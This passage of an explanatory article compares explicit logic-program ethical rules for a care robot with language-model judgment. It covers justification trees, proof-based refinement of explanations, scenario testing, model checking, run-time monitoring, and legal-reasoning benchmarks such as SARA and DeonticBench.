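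The opposite approach gives up fluency for certainty. *Moxia* (2026), a system for mathematical problems, produces its explanations with a component that has no access to the problem or to a language model. This component can only display the recorded steps and cannot add any. On a test set, 4,770 of 4,780 correct answers came with a derivation. For most of the other ten, the system displays a message that no explanation is available. s(CASP)'s templates give a similar guarantee if they are accurate.

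A compromise is to let a model reword the tree and then check the result. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) does this for explanations of statistical predictions about students. Every factor cited has to appear in the text with its observed value, and every number has to come from the original calculation. When building training data, the researchers repair each failed explanation until it passes. For the curtains, a checker would extract the statements from the reworded text and compare them with the tree. It should reject "Ada is undressed" if the tree records only a lack of evidence. Extraction is imperfect, though. In Arunkumar V's study, a language model's extraction and a person's led to the same verdict on 95% of 200 sampled explanations. If the check fails, the robot can fall back on the template.

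### Proving an explanation after the fact

A prover can also improve an ethical explanation that didn't come from a logic program. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) combined GPT-3.5 Turbo with a Prolog-style solver. Take the statement "I crushed the frog":

1. The language model proposes which moral principle the act violates, here the one against physical harm, and lists facts in support.
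2. It translates the facts into clauses, such as `animal(X) :- frog(X)`.
3. The solver works backwards from each possible violation and tries to prove it.
4. If the proof fails or reaches a different violation, the system keeps only the facts that the solver used. The language model then fills the gaps and revises its proposal, and the cycle repeats.

On 166 easier statements, the share of logically valid explanations rose from 40.4% before refinement to 65.1% after three rounds. On 145 harder ones, it rose from 31.7% to 55.2%. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the shares were 22.9% and 10.3%, respectively. Among the valid explanations, the share with unnecessary facts fell from 86.6% to 4.6% on the easier set and from 78.3% to 6.2% on the harder one.

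"Valid" here means that the solver and the language model produced the same violation, which can still be the wrong one. The score for identifying the right violation improved much less, from 0.545 to 0.576 on one set and from 0.541 to 0.591 on the other. The solver also matches words that are merely similar. In the frog example, it matches "pushing force" with "physical harm" at a similarity of 0.823, so nudging a frog off a path could count as harming it.

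Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, replaced the solver with the proof assistant Isabelle and tested the method on everyday and scientific reasoning instead of ethics. With the best of four language models, the system ended with provable explanations for 95%, 90% and 73% of the cases in three sets of 100, compared with 69%, 38% and 31% for an earlier system. It also checks for contradictory premises, which would make anything provable, by trying to prove a falsehood from them. It still relies on a language model to catch premises that are consistent but untrue, such as "all animals are mammals".

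Such a proof shows that an argument supports the verdict, but the robot may have reached the verdict some other way. If a language-model robot left the curtains closed because it misheard Ada, this method could still find a sound argument about privacy. A robot whose logic program made the decision should report that program's derivation, even if a more persuasive argument is available.

### Is a derivation a justification?

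*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* treats an s(CASP) proof as both the explanation of a decision and its justification. Dyoub and colleagues similarly argue that verified ethical behaviour isn't enough for justified trust, because a system must also be able to state the causes of its decisions. There is a good case for accepting a derivation as a sufficient justification. We accept the same from a clerk who applies a regulation correctly and can cite it. If the people affected helped to write the rule, as Townsend and colleagues recommend, they have already debated whether it is right, and the robot shouldn't reopen that debate at the bedside. A derivation also shows exactly which rule or fact to dispute.

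One objection to treating a derivation as a justification is that a bad rule yields an equally tidy derivation. Calegari (2023), in *Explainable and Ethical AI*, uses the example of a robot that has to fight one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja, to rescue a princess. The robot's rule is to choose a guard it is likely to survive, and its chances of survival are 0.3 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja, so it fights the ninja. It can explain this choice completely, but the princess objects because she follows a rule against killing humans. Repeating the derivation wouldn't answer her, because she disputes the rule rather than its application. Calegari suggests that agents should be able to exchange arguments in such cases and explain why the alternatives would have been worse.

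A derivation is enough for an engineer who wants to find a fault, or for an inspector who wants to know whether the robot followed its rules. It isn't enough for somebody who thinks the rule is wrong. A designer can go one step further by storing the purpose and origin of each rule alongside it:

```
purpose(curtain_rule, privacy).
agreed_by(curtain_rule, residents_and_carers).
```

Townsend and colleagues' procedure already produces this information, because the group notes which principles each rule helps or hurts. The robot can then add that the rule protects Ada's privacy and that the home's residents and carers agreed on it.

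Even a true statement of a rule's purpose may not justify a particular refusal. If Ada's window faces an empty field, closed curtains don't give her any more privacy. The derivation is correct and the rule does exist to protect privacy, but her complaint is reasonable. The robot can't settle it by explaining more, but it can tell her who can change the rule.

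## Testing the verdicts and the explanations

Designers discover some bad rules only when a resident complains. They can find many of these earlier by running the program on made-up situations.

### Six tests on three rules

For example, a small program might decide whether a care robot enters Ada's room. The fact `calls` means Ada has pressed her call button, `sign` means there is a do-not-disturb sign on her door, and `fallen` means a sensor has detected a fall.

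```
obligatory(enter) :- calls.
obligatory(enter) :- fallen.
forbidden(enter) :- sign, not fallen.
```

Three yes-or-no facts allow eight situations:

| Ada has called | The sign is up | Ada has fallen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none |
| no | no | yes | enter |
| no | yes | no | stay out |
| no | yes | yes | enter |
| yes | no | no | enter |
| yes | no | yes | enter |
| yes | yes | no | enter and stay out |
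| yes | yes | yes | enter |

Testing starts with conflicts and redundant rules. A solver can produce the table itself if the designer lets it choose the facts:

```
{ calls; sign; fallen }.
conflict :- obligatory(enter), forbidden(enter).
gap :- not obligatory(enter), not forbidden(enter).
```

This gives eight answer sets, one per row. Adding `:- not conflict.` leaves only the one in which Ada calls while the sign is up. In larger programs, a constraint like this saves a lot of reading.

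A logical consistency check would not find this conflict. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* describes such checks as effortless once the rules are in logic, but they only show whether at least one situation satisfies all the rules. These three rules pass because they require nothing when Ada is resting and no sign is up. The designer needs to know that the robot can obey them in every situation.

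To find redundant clauses, the designer deletes each clause in turn and compares the tables. Here each deletion changes two rows, so the program needs all three clauses. A fourth clause, requiring the robot to enter if Ada has both called and fallen, would not change the table. The residents and carers settle the conflict by deciding that Ada's call overrides her own sign, so the designer adds the condition `not calls` to the third clause.

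The next test looks for situations in which no rule applies. With `:- not gap.` the solver returns the first row, where there is no call, no sign and no fall. The robot may have laundry to collect, and nothing determines whether it can go in. Walking into a bedroom can expose somebody, so the designers try a cautious default:

```
forbidden(enter) :- not obligatory(enter).
```

Every situation now has exactly one verdict, but that verdict may be wrong. The third test compares the program's verdicts with people's judgments of the same cases, preferably judgments they made before seeing the program's output. The best cases are ones that were not used to write or learn the rules. This test also catches mistakes such as the misnamed rule in the double-effect program.

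Suppose the carers agree that the robot should leave Ada alone when she is napping with the sign up, but that somebody should check on her if the sign is up and nobody has seen her since yesterday. The program must give the same verdict in both cases because its facts are the same. To distinguish them, it needs a new fact, `unseen`, and a duty to alert a carer.

After that, the designer changes one fact at a time and asks whether the verdict should have changed. Under the cautious default, the sign never makes a difference. The robot enters if Ada has called or fallen and otherwise stays out. (Repeating the redundancy test would show that the clause about the sign is now redundant.) The carers had expected the robot to collect laundry from rooms without a sign, so the designers replace the default with a permission:

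```
obligatory(enter) :- calls.
obligatory(enter) :- fallen.
forbidden(enter) :- sign, not calls, not fallen.
permitted(enter) :- not forbidden(enter).
```

The fifth test removes facts, as if a sensor had failed. If the sign is up but the camera can't read the door, `sign` is missing and the robot may walk in on Ada. Replacing `sign` with `not -sign` fixes this, because the robot then stays out unless the camera reports that there is no sign.

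Removing `fallen` is more serious. If the sign is up and Ada hasn't called, the robot leaves her on the floor. The same change wouldn't help, because a fall detector reports falls and not their absence, so the robot would enter all the time. It needs a separate duty:

```
obligatory(alert(carer)) :- not working(fall_detector).
```

In the last test, which covers the explanations, the designer labels each clause, saves the derivation for each situation, and checks that the explanation mentions only clauses in that derivation. This catches false explanations of correct verdicts, such as the robot saying it came because Ada had fallen when it came because she called. An s(CASP) justification tree passes automatically because it is the derivation, but sentences that a template or a language model generates from the tree still need checking.

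Another useful test is to delete the cited clause and run the program again. If the verdict stays the same, as it does when Ada has both called and fallen, the explanation has left out a reason.

### Tools for checking rules and robots

The table treats each situation as a single moment. Suppose one rule requires the robot to reach a fallen resident within a minute, and another requires it to knock and wait two minutes at any door with a sign. If the resident is behind such a door, the robot can't obey both rules, but the table shows no conflict because both let the robot enter.

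In 2023, Yaman and colleagues presented SLEECVAL, a tool that translates SLEEC rules into tock-CSP, a notation for processes in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of time. A refinement checker then detects conflicting and redundant rules by testing whether one process can do everything that another can. In the same year, Feng and colleagues built a tool that shows experts the conflicts, redundancies and concerns in a set of rules while they are drafting it.

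These tools check only the rules. To check the robot's decisions, an engineer can use model checking. The engineer describes the robot and its surroundings as a set of states with possible steps between them, and writes the required property in temporal logic. The checker explores every state the robot could reach, and if the property fails, it can return a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

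For the robot that serves Omar, the property to check might be that it never refuses water to a patient who isn't fasting. For an agent that ranks its rules, the property might be that it breaks a rule only when every alternative would break one at least as important. Costantini cites work that uses a framework called MCAPL to check agents' ethical choices. Checking a choice against a ranking doesn't show that the ranking is right, so the agent could pass even if somebody had ranked laundry above falls.

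The number of states can grow very quickly as the engineer adds facts to the model. Costantini also notes that engineers usually have to rewrite the agent in the checker's language, at least partly by hand, with no guarantee that the new version behaves like the original. Theorem proving avoids listing states by deriving the property from a formula that describes all possible runs, but a person often has to guide the proof.

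Run-time monitoring watches the real robot at work. In one method, called trace expressions, the designer specifies which events are allowed in each state, and a monitor compares them with what happens. In most cases the time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of events. Costantini's own monitoring expressions can have four parts. For a call from Ada, they might be:

- what has happened: Ada has called
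- what should be true: the robot reaches her room within two minutes
- what would make this irrelevant: Ada cancels the call
- what to do otherwise: alert a carer

These methods give different guarantees:

| Method | What a pass establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-set checker | the formal rules contain none of the conflicts or redundancies it looks for | the formal rules mean the same as the English ones |
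| Model checking | the property is true in every run of the model | the model matches the robot and its surroundings |
| Theorem proving | the property follows from the description of the robot | the description is accurate |
| Run-time monitoring | the robot has not yet broken a monitored property | the monitor receives correct events, and somebody chose the right properties |
| Test scenarios | the robot behaved correctly in those scenarios | the scenarios include the critical ones |

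Costantini recommends combining checks before deployment with monitoring afterwards. A robot that learns new rules may no longer match the model that the engineers checked.

### Explicit rules compared with language models

A designer could instead give the written rules to a language model and let it decide. The most detailed comparisons of the two approaches come from law, especially SARA, a set of 376 cases based on nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. SARA includes a hand-written Prolog translation of every rule and case.

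Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested models on the 100 cases that ask for an amount of tax. The models answered directly, wrote a Prolog program for both the rules and the facts, or wrote only the facts and used the hand-coded rules. In the last method, they also saw five similar cases with their translations. A program that failed to run counted as no answer. The table gives the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and cases without an answer:

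| Model | Direct answer | Model writes rules and facts | Model writes facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

All three OpenAI models did best with hand-coded rules. When the models had to write the rules themselves, only o3 got more cases right than it did by answering directly, though all four gave fewer wrong answers. Requiring two methods to agree reduced errors further. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same amount directly and with the hand-coded rules, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, and left 53 unanswered. This works well for a robot that can call a person, if that person has time to handle about half the cases.

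Models may score well on SARA partly because they remember the cases from training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, changed the numbers in the cases and the rules. On true-or-false questions that require calculation, GPT-5's direct accuracy fell from 98% to 73%. When it translated the cases for a Prolog program with hand-coded rules, its accuracy stayed at 95%. Some of the fall may instead come from small arithmetic slips, which could make a false statement look true because the false statements in the altered cases differed from the right amount by only 1% to 5%.

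Prolog didn't always help. On questions that need no calculation, GPT-5 scored 90% when it answered directly and 81% when it used Prolog. This matters for robots because the curtain rule contains no arithmetic. But in these tests the models had to turn English descriptions into facts, and mistakes in that step lowered the Prolog scores. A robot gets most of its facts from sensors, which make different kinds of errors.

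Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, collected 6,232 tasks about taxes, baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. There were no hand-coded rules to use, so a model that used Prolog had to write the rules too. These are scores out of 100 on the hardest tasks, with worked examples in the Prolog prompts:

| Task | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, Prolog | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog |
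|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 15.9 | 33.1 | 41.2 | 21.6 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 52.3 | 6.2 | 85.8 |
| Tax, true or false | 54.0 | 28.7 | 70.0 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 61.4 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Housing law | 18.4 | 46.8 | 32.1 | 42.9 |

Neither method is consistently better, and the margins of error reach almost 20 points. The worked examples also matter. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5.7 on baggage fees with Prolog, slightly less than when it answered directly. Dou and colleagues also examined the hard cases that three OpenAI models failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule, which a solver can't correct.

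Tools other than a logic solver can also help. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) lets models search the rules as a file and run Python code. GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax amounts rose from 30% to 60%, but the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B's fell from 34% to 11%.

Language models can also get basic inferences about duty wrong. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024. GPT-4o, the best of them, was right 84% of the time without examples and 97% with them. Most of the models had trouble inferring that an obligatory action is permitted, but tended to accept the equivalent inference that an impermissible action isn't obligatory. A program with the clause `permitted(A) :- obligatory(A).` can't accept one of these inferences and reject the other.

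Some of the expected answers are debatable, though. One test item treats "You must take care of your health" as implying "You can choose to take care of your health", an inference GPT-4o reasonably rejected. In another, first-year students must submit assignments and Mia isn't a first-year student. The test counts it as an error to conclude that Mia needn't submit them, but a logic program that treats an unproved duty as absent is designed to draw that conclusion.

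The strongest models in these studies date from 2025, so newer ones probably do better when they answer directly. For a robot with a few dozen rules, the results with hand-coded rules are still the most relevant, because a team can write and check that many.

### When the rules run out

Suppose smoke fills the corridor while Ada is asleep with the sign up. The repaired program gives a definite but wrong verdict that keeps the robot out of her room. The search for gaps can't find this problem because the table has no column for smoke.

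OpenAI gives a similar reason for relying more on judgment. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A model with good judgment would wake Ada even though nobody had written a rule about smoke.

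This is a strong objection to running a general assistant on explicit rules, because people can ask it for anything, but it is weaker for a robot with one job. Designers can list everything the robot can do and work out when each action would be harmful and when somebody would need it. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 situations, and a solver can check them all for conflicts and gaps. Testers can't check a model's judgment this way, because they can't list all the situations it might be used in. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

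OpenAI's Model Spec still relies on rules too. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes its values as still "deontological principles and rules of action" and notes that its red lines haven't changed. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A robot's set of agreed cases can have the same fault if everybody contributes easy ones.

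The reply works only if the designers have listed the right facts, and in Ada's case they forgot smoke. They can reduce this risk by letting a language model watch for anything out of the ordinary and report it as a fact:

```
obligatory(alert(carer)) :- unusual.
```

The model can make the robot call for help but can't lift a prohibition, so its mistakes cause only unnecessary alarms. This is a sensible use of judgment in a narrow task, but it takes time. If there is smoke in the corridor, the robot alerts a carer and waits outside Ada's door until somebody comes.
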